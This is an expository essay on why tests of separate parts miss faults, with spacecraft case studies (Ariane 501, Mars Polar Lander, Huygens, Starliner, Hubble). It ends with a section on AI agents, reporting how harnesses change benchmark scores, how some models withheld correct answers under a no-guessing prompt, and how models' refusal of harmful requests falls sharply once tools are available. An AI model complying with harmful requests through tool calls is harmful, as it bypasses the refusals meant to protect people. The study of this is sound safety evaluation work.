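The low number of reports is a poor reason to drop the vibration tests. As in unit tests, a joint that cracks during vibration may not lose contact until the thermal tests, so the report will count toward thermal vacuum. Counting reports also gives a broken antenna bracket the same weight as a mistyped entry in a procedure. To judge the vibration tests fairly, somebody would have to trace each later failure back to the stress that started it and consider how serious it would have been in orbit.

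### How many late failures needed the whole spacecraft?

The usual reason for testing the whole spacecraft is to find emergent behavior, which no test of a single unit can reveal. These tests also find many ordinary defects in single units, such as a solder splash on a circuit board. A bench test could have found the splash months earlier, when it would have been much easier to repair.

But better unit tests could have prevented at most about 0.9 of the 4.1 failures per satellite. Wright and Arnheim traced about half of the escapes to before the hardware reached spacecraft assembly. Some of these came from badly made or badly designed units or from failed parts, and others from faults in the wiring and layout, which no unit test covers. The other half arose during assembly, when technicians installed something wrongly or made a poor bond. Catching the escapes that unit tests can't find would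 have taken closer inspection and better tests during assembly.

The failures that did need thermal vacuum weren't all emergent either. If a technician leaves a gap in an insulation blanket, it may show only in vacuum, but it is still a mistake in one item. Conversely, an escape may be an interaction between two units that an earlier test of the pair missed. Wright and Arnheim sorted failures by the test that should have found them, so we can't tell from their categories how many arose between parts that were sound on their own.

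Engineers also had to classify the failures after the fact, using their judgment. A wire found broken in the chamber may have been intact during the unit test and broken during installation, but it is easy to say afterward that the unit test should have found it. Even with the discrepancy report, Wright and Arnheim could describe 0.9 failures per satellite only as possibly related to thermal vacuum.

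More importantly, Wright and Arnheim excluded changes to flight software, procedural errors, failures that nobody could verify and reports with too little documentation. Any of these could easily include interactions. For example, engineers couldn't reproduce Mars Pathfinder's early resets before it landed, and they later fixed them by changing the software. Under Wright and Arnheim's rules, such a fault on one of the 39 satellites could have been excluded both as an unverified failure and as a software change. They also left out one-of-a-kind satellites, which would probably have more surprises. Their figures are good evidence that hardware defects often escape early tests, but they only weakly support the idea that interactions are rare.

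In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), the computer scientist Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She reports that the errors that could endanger the spacecraft arose mostly because the written requirements differed from what the system needed to work, or because the programmers had misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the system.

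A test that compares a program with its written requirements can't find an error in those requirements. Suppose they call for a switch to the backup sensor whenever the main one sends no data for one second. The program does this and passes. On the spacecraft, the main sensor sends no data for two seconds each time it recalibrates, so the program switches to the backup even though the main sensor is working.

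Lutz's study covers only two spacecraft, both designed in the 1970s, and only errors that remained until integration, so it can't show how many errors earlier tests had caught. Engineers could find errors of this kind before the spacecraft is finished. Someone who knows about the sensor's recalibration could spot the mistake by reading the requirement, and a program tested with a real sensor would fail quickly, provided the test lasted long enough to include a recalibration.

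### When a repair calls for another whole-spacecraft test

Almost every spacecraft has failures in thermal vacuum testing, so almost every project has to open its spacecraft for repairs and then decide whether to put it back into the chamber.

Welch and colleagues collected data on 350 space vehicles from six manufacturers, tested between 2000 and 2016. Only 41 vehicles, or 12 percent, had a retest, which they defined as an unplanned return to thermal vacuum to check a repair or change. Completing an interrupted test did not count.

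| Type of program | Share of vehicles retested |
|---|---|
| Military | 18% |
| Commercial | 11% |
| Civil government | 5% |
| All | 12% |

The civil figure represents only about two vehicles. An earlier study of 29 national security vehicles found a much higher rate, 38 percent, which was one reason for the larger study.

Suppose the receiver fails in the chamber. Technicians remove it, replace a chip and test it again alone. The military standard calls for at least one minute of random vibration along each of three axes, plus three thermal cycles. If the receiver passes, the engineers know that it works, but not yet whether the technicians reinstalled it properly.

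To reach the receiver, the technicians may have unplugged a dozen cables and moved the box next to it. A functional test at room temperature will probably reveal a cable plugged into the wrong socket. But there may also be a gap in the soft filler that carries heat from the receiver to its panel, and that gap might cause trouble only in a vacuum.

Welch and colleagues list 16 considerations for the decision and set no threshold for any of them. The case for a retest becomes stronger when:

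- technicians have removed many units or disturbed a large part of the spacecraft;
- a removed unit gives off a lot of heat and depends on good contact with its panel;
- technicians have reconnected radio-frequency cables, which can suffer electrical discharges in vacuum, or plugged in connectors that they couldn't see;
- the unit was hard to reach, so that they may have damaged its neighbors;
- the mission has no backup for the unit;
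- no test of a smaller assembly can show that the unit works with the others again.

A unit test, a careful inspection and a functional test of the spacecraft are probably enough for a low-power unit that has a backup and sits just behind an access panel. If technicians had to remove three hard-to-reach radio amplifiers with no backup, it would be hard to justify flying without a retest.

Between these extremes, engineers can often resolve a specific doubt without putting the whole spacecraft in the chamber. They can X-ray a connector or use ultrasound to look for gaps in the filler. If the repaired equipment forms a complete panel or subsystem, they can test only that part in vacuum. If the doubt concerns temperature but not vacuum, they can cycle the whole spacecraft in air, although its temperature will change faster and moisture may condense on it. Welch and colleagues recommend testing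 at the lowest complete level of assembly that can restore confidence.

On a large national security program, a retest can take six months or more after the repairs are finished. It also wears the hardware, because it warms and cools units by 50 °C or more. In space, a unit inside the spacecraft typically warms and cools by about 15 °C on each orbit if the spacecraft is in low orbit, and by about 5 °C a day if it is in geosynchronous orbit. The manufacturer may therefore see a retest as riskier than skipping it, while the customer worries about what the technicians disturbed during the repairs. Welch and colleagues knew who made the decision in 37 cases. The manufacturer and customer made it together in 21 of them, and the customer alone ordered a retest in three.

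The companies gave the main reason for 34 of the 41 retests. Of these, 26 were to check workmanship, 6 to check the design, and 2 to check both. Problems at the interfaces between systems played a part in about 23 of the 34, either alone or together with a fault in a unit. Interfaces therefore mattered much more here than Wright and Arnheim's examples of escapes suggest. But these cases aren't typical, because a unit test can't rule out a fault between units, so such a fault is more likely to lead to a retest.

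On average, the retests found less than one new failure each. A retest is meant to show that the repair worked, so it can be useful even when it finds nothing new. Judging whether the retests were necessary would require comparing the flight records of retested spacecraft with those of spacecraft that were repaired but not retested, and Welch and colleagues didn't examine how the latter performed in orbit. The share of vehicles retested fell from 17 percent in the first three years of the period to 4 percent in the last three, and one can't tell from their data whether it was sensible to do fewer retests or whether this increased the risk.

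The same problem is worse for failures that engineers find after the thermal vacuum test. Wright and Arnheim counted 3.4 of these per satellite, and report that many were repaired without another environmental test of the spacecraft. By then the launch date is close and the chamber may be in use for another project's satellite. Before the first test, when no unit has failed and there is less deadline pressure, a project can decide which units it would not fly after a repair without a retest.

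## Flight failures that tests of separate parts did not reveal

Those factory records cover faults found on the ground, while technicians could still open the spacecraft. Other faults appeared only in flight. When such a fault ends a mission, an inquiry usually establishes what engineers had tested, at which level, and which test might have exposed the fault. In the five cases below, engineers had usually not tested the relevant parts together, but testing a single part with the inputs it would meet in flight could often have found the fault too.

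### Ariane 5 and the inertial units from Ariane 4

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) sets out the findings of the inquiry board, which Lions chaired.

The rocket carried two identical inertial units, one active and one backup. An inertial unit measures how a rocket turns and accelerates, and calculates its orientation and speed. The main computer used these data to steer the rocket by swiveling its engine nozzles. The units' design, including the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

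One part of the software aligned the unit before launch, while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This had helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The alignment function therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off and produced meaningless numbers.

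One of those numbers depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and it led to the accident:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number became too large for the 16-bit integer into which the software converted it, which can't exceed 32,767.
2. The failed conversion shut down the backup unit's processor, as the specification required after any error of this kind.
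3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer used it as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

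Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if the error comes from a random hardware fault, because the backup probably still works. It doesn't help against a software error, since both units run the same program. On this flight, the rule switched off two units whose hardware worked.

The developers had looked for conversions that could fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The variable that depended on horizontal speed did have a margin on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

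The tests had the same omission. Engineers thoroughly tested the inertial unit in environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but they never simulated Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. They could have done so on a bench, using a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and electrical signals to imitate its acceleration. Lions concludes that this test would have exposed the fault.

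A second opportunity came with the closed-loop simulations. In these, the real main computer steers a simulated rocket, and the rocket's simulated motion determines what the sensors report next. Engineers ran many such simulations with real equipment, but used software models in place of the inertial units. They had originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals. In 1992 they dropped the plan for four reasons:

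- They considered the units fully qualified by their own tests.
- The electronics that would produce the artificial signals weren't precise enough to test the navigation software.
- They could simulate failures of a unit with a model but not with the real one.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulator in steps of 6, which made it harder to connect them.

Lions and his board accepted these points as technically valid, but disagreed with the decision. Engineers could have shown the precision of the navigation by analysis, so a less precise simulation with the real units would have been more useful. The first reason also depended on an unwritten assumption that the flight would match the conditions in the units' specification. The units were qualified for those conditions, which did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

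The board concluded that the bench test would have exposed the fault, but only that the simulation could have. After the accident, engineers ran the inertial unit's software on a computer with the trajectory from the flight, and it reproduced the units' failure. This is unusually good evidence for a claim about what a test would have shown. It also shows that the fault could appear without a complete rocket or even a complete control system. The fault did not appear in the models, probably because they were built to imitate the units' normal output, which did not require including the unprotected conversion.

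Ariane 5's engineers had followed the principle of checking at each level what they couldn't check at the one before. This avoids duplicate work, but if a lower level leaves a gap, no later test is meant to fill it. The corrective measures in the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996) include deliberate overlaps between the tests of equipment, stages and the whole system. They also include simulations of real trajectories and the use of real equipment wherever possible.

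### A false touchdown on Mars Polar Lander

Contact with Mars Polar Lander ended as planned when it prepared to enter the Martian atmosphere on December 3, 1999, but NASA never heard from it again. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be sure what happened. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had little doubt about the probable cause, which JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* identifies as software that treated the unfolding of the landing legs as a touchdown.

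The lander was supposed to unfold its three legs at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, while still hanging from its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg would signal contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the lander from tipping over. But the jolt of unfolding the legs could briefly trigger the same sensors.

The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. It was not supposed to act on the sensors until the lander was 40 meters above the ground. At that point, it checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The jolt was over by then, so the sensors passed, but the software had kept the earlier record of a touchdown. It would have stopped the engines immediately, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second. The team working on the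 next lander fixed the fault with one line of code that clears the record.

Whether a false signal caused this depended on its length. If it lasted $d$ milliseconds, with $d$ between 10 and 20, the chance that two readings fell within it was

$$\frac{d - 10}{10}.$$

A 12-millisecond signal from just one leg had a 20 percent chance of stopping the engines early, and a signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of the similar lander planned for 2001 in a cold vacuum chamber. The signals lasted between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds. In both tests at least one leg's signal exceeded 20 milliseconds, so the engines would have stopped early.

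Before launch, different people had tested each part of this sequence. A leg test on June 16, 1997, showed the false signals, but nobody recognized their importance. Two weeks later, the software team went through the touchdown code line by line. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signals, wasn't there.

To protect against false signals, a system requirement prohibited the use of sensor data above a certain altitude, but it didn't mention the signals themselves. The software specification left out this prohibition, so no software test covered it. The team did test a sensor that was permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the rest of the logic. JPL believes an ordinary software test would have caught the fault if the specification had called for protection against brief false signals.

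On June 4, 1998, engineers unfolded the legs on the actual spacecraft with the touchdown software running. This test combined the legs, sensors and software, but technicians had wired the sensors incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so the software received no signals from them. The technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the footpads and the software registered no touchdown. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, and the software registered a touchdown, but nobody repeated the unfolding. The second push showed that the sensors could signal a real touchdown, but it did not test whether the software would ignore a false signal.

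According to JPL, repeating the test might have revealed the fault. It seems a repeat could also have missed it, because the stored touchdown value had no effect until the software was allowed to stop the engines. If the engineers had ended the test once the legs locked into place, they would have noticed the problem only by looking at the stored value. An engineer eventually found the fault by accident during a test of the 2001 lander. He pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, let go when he realized his mistake, and was surprised to see the software shut down the engines prematurely.

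NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) gives inadequate software design and system testing as the underlying cause. It also says the project, which had to build an orbiter as well as the lander, was underfunded by at least 30 percent, and that this led to shortcomings in analysis and testing. JPL recommends that engineers rerun any important test they know was flawed, and any test whose hardware or software they have since changed.

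JPL's board also found an error that probably played no part in the loss but shows how a test's setup can hide a fault. The software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no commands arrived for a certain time, but after landing it skipped this check until a first command had arrived. If the receiver had failed during the descent, no command could have arrived, and this part of the software would never have switched to the backup. Engineers had run several tests that continued from the descent into surface operations. But after each simulated landing, they sent commands to set up the receiver failure they wanted to study. Those commands arrived through the working receiver, so the software stopped skipping the check and the tests did not reveal the error.

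The same launch carried Deep Space 2, two small probes designed to hit the surface at high speed. Managers had cancelled a planned impact test of the complete probe because of cost and schedule. Both probes were silent after their expected landing. JPL identified four plausible causes but no probable one, so it isn't known whether the cancelled test would have prevented the loss.

### Huygens and the Doppler shift in its data

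The European probe Huygens traveled to Saturn aboard NASA's Cassini spacecraft and was meant to parachute onto the moon Titan while sending its data to Cassini. In the original plan, Cassini approached at nearly 6 kilometers per second. This motion would squeeze the radio signal through the Doppler effect, so every frequency in it would rise by the same fraction. At 5.6 kilometers per second, the fraction is

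$$\frac{v}{c} = \frac{5.6}{299{,}792} \approx 19 \text{ parts per million.}$$

The probe's own clock would add another 5 or 6 parts per million, for a total of about 24.

The shift affects both the carrier, the radio wave that carries the data, and the rate at which the data arrive. The Space Review's *How Huygens avoided disaster* reports that engineers at Alenia Spazio, the Italian company that built the radio link, had anticipated the change in the carrier but not the change in the data rate. The probe sent 16,384 symbols per second, so a receiver that did not correct for a shift of 24 parts per million would slip by a whole symbol about every 2.5 seconds.

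The receiver had a circuit to correct its timing. *Model of Receiver Design Flaw* (Popken, 2004) explains that one setting, which engineers couldn't change in flight, made the corrections too weak for the planned mission. The circuit's design came from spacecraft command receivers, where it worked well at much lower data rates. On Huygens, a stronger signal could make the problem worse, because the receiver halved its corrections when the signal exceeded certain levels.

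During development, engineers had tested the receiver with different carrier frequencies but always with the normal data rate. A moving transmitter shifts both by the same fraction, so the receiver passed a test under conditions that the probe's motion could never produce. Popken says that the engineers would have discovered the fault if they had also varied the data rate.

*How Lack of Information Sharing Jeopardized the NASA/ESA Cassini/Huygens Mission to Saturn*, a case study in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, reports that no test before launch accurately reproduced the mission's Doppler shift. The project had passed up a full-scale radio test for budget reasons. In routine checks during the flight to Saturn, the probe sent its data to Cassini through a cable, so there was no relative motion to cause a Doppler shift.

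Boris Smeds, an ESA engineer, proposed a more realistic test from Earth. According to ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response*, he found that almost all the necessary equipment was already available. The mission committee approved his plan when he resubmitted it six months later. On February 3 and 4, 2000, a large ground antenna sent an imitation of the probe's signal to the receivers on Cassini. *Huygens Radio Link In-Flight Performance* (Pérez-Ayúcar, Couzin and colleagues, 2005) reports that the receiver worked normally without a Doppler shift. When the engineers shifted the carrier and the data together, as the planned approach would, data were missing or corrupted. In the real mission, the fault could have caused the loss of 80 to 90 percent of the data.

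Ground tests on spare and engineering models then confirmed the problem, according to ESA's *Huygens communications link enquiry board report* (2000). An equivalent test before launch would almost certainly have found it.

Since the engineers couldn't repair the receiver, they replanned Cassini's first orbits around Saturn so that the spacecraft would approach the probe more slowly. They also switched the probe on early so that four hours of warming would bring its clock closer to the right frequency. According to NASA (2013), the replanning caused conflict between the Cassini and Huygens scientists, because the best solution for Huygens threatened some of Cassini's observations.

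On January 14, 2005, Cassini received all the data that one of the Huygens probe's two radio channels sent during the planned mission, plus about 70 more minutes from the surface. An unrelated operational mistake lost the data from the other channel.

NASA's *Test Telecommunications Links End-to-End, and Don't Forget the Doppler* (2004) recommends testing the whole radio link and accounting for Doppler shift. The second recommendation matters as much as the first, because Huygens could have passed a test that included every real part of the link if the transmitter had been stationary and so produced no Doppler shift.

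### Starliner's clock and a mission tested in segments

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first orbital test flight, without a crew, on December 20, 2019. The capsule copied the mission time from its Atlas V rocket too early in the countdown, which left its clock about 11 hours off.

The error did no visible harm during the ascent. After the capsule separated from the rocket, the wrong time caused it to miss the engine burn that should have put it into a stable orbit. It instead used its small thrusters as if it had reached a later phase of the mission, which wasted propellant. Trouble with the radio link delayed commands from the ground. Controllers got the capsule into a safe orbit, but it no longer had enough propellant to reach the International Space Station. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

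Boeing had tested the mission in segments. A joint test with the rocket's maker, United Launch Alliance, covered the launch but ended when the capsule separated. Boeing tested the later phases separately. In February 2020, its managers said the team had thought it more sensible to run many short tests than a single test from launch to docking, which would have taken more than 25 hours. They acknowledged that the joint test would have revealed the problem if it had continued through the first engine firing.

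This would have taken far less than 25 hours, because the firing was due only about a quarter of an hour after separation. Boeing could have kept its test segments and run each one past the start of the next, as long as the capsule's actual clock reading carried over. If a test instead begins at separation, engineers have to enter a starting time, and entering the correct one removes the fault from the test, much as the commands after each simulated Mars landing did.

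While Starliner was in orbit, engineers searched its software for other errors and found one in the instructions for discarding the service module, which holds the main engines. After separating, the service module could have fired the wrong thrusters and struck the crew module. The engineers sent up a correction a few hours before landing. Boeing had used an emulator in the ground tests instead of the real thruster controller, a decision similar to the one about Ariane 5's inertial units.

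In 2020, a joint review by NASA and Boeing produced 80 recommendations, including longer tests of the combined hardware and software. Starliner reached the International Space Station on its second uncrewed flight, in May 2022.

### Hubble's mirror, a defect in a single part

The Hubble Space Telescope's fault was different from these cases, though it is often mentioned with them. Soon after launching the telescope in April 1990, NASA discovered that its images were blurred. Its 2.4-meter main mirror was too flat near the edge by about 2 micrometers, roughly one-fiftieth the width of a human hair.

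The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the mirror very precisely to the wrong shape. The optical instrument it relied on to measure the surface had a lens 1.3 millimeters out of place. Perkin-Elmer used the same instrument to guide the polishing and to check the result, so the mirror passed. Two other instruments had shown signs of an error, but Perkin-Elmer dismissed the signs because it considered those instruments less accurate.

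Nobody tested the assembled telescope by sending light through it and examining the image. Such a test would have caught an escape rather than an emergent fault, because the mirror was faulty on its own and would have blurred images in any telescope of the same design. Testing the whole telescope at full precision would have been expensive, but the error was so large that a much cruder test would have revealed it. A second, independent measurement of the mirror would also have revealed it, if the manufacturer had been willing to believe the result.

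Hubble was also unusual in that astronauts could reach it. They installed optics to correct the error in December 1993.

### Comparing the five cases

The table lists the test that each project omitted or altered, and a smaller test that could have found the same fault.

| Case | What had passed | Wider test omitted or altered | Would it have shown the fault? | Smaller test that could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
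| Ariane 501 | Inertial unit, in environmental tests | Closed-loop simulation used a model of the unit | It could have | Bench test of the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Mars Polar Lander | Touchdown software, and sensors after rewiring | Engineers didn't repeat the leg test after correcting the wiring | It might have | Software test with brief false signals |
| Huygens | Receiver, with different carrier frequencies | No full radio test with the mission's Doppler shift before launch | Almost certainly, since a test in flight did | Receiver test with a shifted data rate |
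| Starliner's clock | Launch and later phases, separately | Joint test ended at separation | Yes, according to Boeing | Capsule test with a realistic rocket clock during the countdown |
| Hubble | Mirror, measured with a faulty instrument | No image test of the assembled telescope | Yes, even a crude one | Independent measurement of the mirror |

Smaller tests could have revealed each of these faults, but only if someone had first realized which condition mattered. For example, an engineer would have needed to suspect that horizontal speed could affect Ariane 5's alignment function. An engineer who simulates the complete flight already uses the right trajectory and can find the fault without suspecting it.

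A test of many parts together can still miss a fault if it leaves out the conditions that would expose it. The leg test on Mars Polar Lander included all the real parts, but they were wired incorrectly. A radio test of Huygens without motion would have used the real receiver and still missed the fault. A project that can't reproduce everything can therefore benefit from considering which inputs each part will receive in flight, as well as which parts to include.

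### Why inquiries can't show how often omitted tests do harm

Agencies investigate missions that failed or nearly failed, but not missions that succeeded without a certain test. Inquiry reports therefore can't show that omitting a system test usually leads to disaster.

Inquiry reports on failed missions are not enough to work out the risk of omitting a system test, because they leave out the missions that omitted it and came to no harm. In an invented example, 100 missions omit an important system test, and four of them fail because of a fault the test would have found. Another 100 run the test, and one fails because of a fault it missed. Four of the five inquiry reports would describe missions that omitted the test, but none would cover the other 96. The reports could look the same if only eight missions had omitted the test and four of those had failed, although the risk from omitting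 it would then be 50 percent instead of 4. The true risk may lie between these figures or outside that range.

No ground test reproduces a flight completely. The testing for every mission omits something, so an inquiry into almost any failure will find a test that engineers could have run.

NASA's independent team compared three successful missions (Mars Global Surveyor, Mars Pathfinder and Deep Space 1) with three that failed (Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2). It found that testing on the failed missions was inadequate, whereas Mars Global Surveyor and Pathfinder rigorously followed sound principles. The pattern isn't perfect, since the team rated Deep Space 1 as mixed and Pathfinder reached Mars with a software fault that its engineers had already seen on the ground.

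Six missions are also very few. There are 20 ways to choose three missions from six, so a characteristic that three missions shared, but that had nothing to do with success, would have a 1 in 20 chance of belonging to exactly the three successes. If the team considered a few dozen characteristics, one or two might match by luck. Two of the failed missions also belonged to the same project and shared its budget and manager, so they hardly count as separate evidence. And the team knew which missions had failed when it judged their tests.

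Knowing how a mission failed makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. Before Mars Polar Lander arrived, a team of more than 50 technical experts listed the ways in which the landing could fail. JPL reports that the list included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software and its tests satisfied the experts, so they had no reason to single out that danger from the many others. Lions notes that reviewers deal successfully with thousands of problems and potential failures in a program the size of Ariane 5. JPL's board warned readers not to reject all the cost-saving methods of the failed Mars projects just because the missions were lost.

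Estimating the risk of omitting a test requires knowing which tests each mission omitted, including the missions that succeeded, preferably from records written before launch. The lists of exceptions that Gill and colleagues propose for Artemis could provide this if space agencies kept such lists for every mission and later compared them with what happened in flight.

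## How AI models behave differently inside agent systems

Ariane 5's inertial units worked until they received inputs that no bench test had supplied. An AI model gets most of its inputs from the software around it, so it may also behave differently once engineers give it tools, real accounts and other agents to work with. Rocket makers can rarely check this by experiment, but AI researchers often can, because they can copy a model exactly and change only what surrounds it.

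### Four levels, from a model to a group of agents

A model is a trained network that takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. Suppose a company wants to use one to pay its invoices. To test the model alone, an evaluator pastes an invoice into a prompt and asks whether the company should pay. Engineers then add a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, lists its tools, controls how much of its earlier work it sees and carries out its actions. Next they connect the harness to a live bank account. Finally, the company may run several agents, one to read the invoices and another to approve them.

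| Level | What it adds | How behavior can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Text in, text out | Depends on the prompt |
| Model with harness | Instructions, tool descriptions, memory | The model sees different information and can respond with an action instead of words |
| Agent with live tools and permissions | Real files, accounts and networks | Actions have lasting effects, and their results become the next input |
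| Several agents on shared infrastructure | Messages from other agents, common storage and passwords | One agent's error or discovery can spread to the rest |

If the harness shows the model only the last ten invoices, the model can't detect that the newest one duplicates an older one. When an agent makes payments from a live account, a payment may go through even though the bank's reply never arrives, and an agent that tries again pays twice. When two agents work together, the one that approves payments may treat the other's summary as already checked.

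The lowest two levels overlap. Testing a model requires some software to send it a prompt and record the answer, so a "model test" is a test with a very simple harness, much as a bench test of a receiver is a test with a laboratory power supply.

To test whether a higher level changes behavior, researchers can keep the model fixed and change one thing around it. If a new harness changed every model's score by the same amount, evaluators could still test models alone and apply a correction. They can't if the size of the change depends on the model, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

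### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, made up of puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. It also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much private text the model writes to work through a problem before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

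| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between their scores ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort.

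The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and shortens long conversations by replacing older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

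OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark, using tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each turn the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

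OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also had an interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize's runs with Astra support the same conclusion, and they are stronger evidence because ARC Prize doesn't sell the model.

The table also shows that the benefit of more reasoning effort depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter, where scores are already close to 100. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps the model puts more of its thinking into the notes when it can't reason privately, but ARC Prize gives no explanation.

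ARC Prize wants to compare all models under the same conditions and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games without special help. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products. Neither harness is the correct one, but it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated but misleading comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol had used the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92.

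### Comparisons across many models and harnesses

One model on one benchmark could be an unusual case. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried to separate the effects of model and harness more widely, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The tasks covered coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. On several benchmarks, they gave the models a choice of surroundings: a harness built for that kind of task or a general-purpose one. (They call this software a scaffold and use "harness" for the program that runs the tests.)

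Kapoor and colleagues say that the scaffold, the software around the model, dramatically affects both accuracy and cost. Earlier rankings mostly couldn't show this because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models with the same scaffold. A difference between two published scores could therefore come from the model, the scaffold, or both.

They also read the agents' logs, with help from a language model, and found faults that the scores did not show. One scaffold for an airline customer-service test leaked test data to the model. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. Other scaffolds could fail without an error message, which made the model look less capable than it was. Keeping the model fixed was also difficult, because some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice.

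A web research benchmark shows how a prompt and a model can interact. The prompt told agents not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld correct answers they had found because they couldn't be sure the information was sufficient. The same instruction might well improve the results of a model that guesses too readily, so an evaluator couldn't correct for its effect by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

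The models in this work date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on a well-designed scaffold. The Astra results give little reason to think they no longer depend on one at all.

### Refusing in conversation and with tools

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and often measure refusal in conversation. But a model with tools can comply without saying anything, by writing a command for the harness to carry out.

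Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusal carries over. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test set, and gave them to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The requests kept their original wording while the surroundings changed step by step:

1. In the conversation condition, the model had no tools and answered in words.
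2. Agent framing added general instructions that encouraged tool use, but still no tools.
3. In the next condition, the model could see a list of tools, including some that could carry out the request, but the prompt asked for an answer in words.
4. In the last, the prompt told the model to carry out the request with a tool.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, averaged over three phrasings of the instruction for each condition. The last row gives simple means of the eight models.

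| Model | Conversation | Agent framing | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
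| Average | 92.2 | 94.3 | 68.9 | 53.0 |

Agent framing had little effect on refusal. Average refusal fell by 25 points when tools became visible, even though the prompt asked for a text response, and by another 16 when the prompt asked for action. Contradictory instructions may explain some of the drop with visible tools, because the agent framing still told the model to write a tool call. When Rodríguez and colleagues removed that instruction, refusal averaged 76.5 percent, still well below the 92.2 percent in conversation.

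The models also reacted very differently from one another. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B each refused about 94 percent of requests in conversation, but when told to act, Gemma refused 78 percent and Llama fewer than 10 percent. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.24, where 1 would mean the same order in both. The model gpt-oss-20b refused most often in both conditions. Among the other seven, the correlation is slightly negative, so their conversation scores don't predict how they rank with tools.

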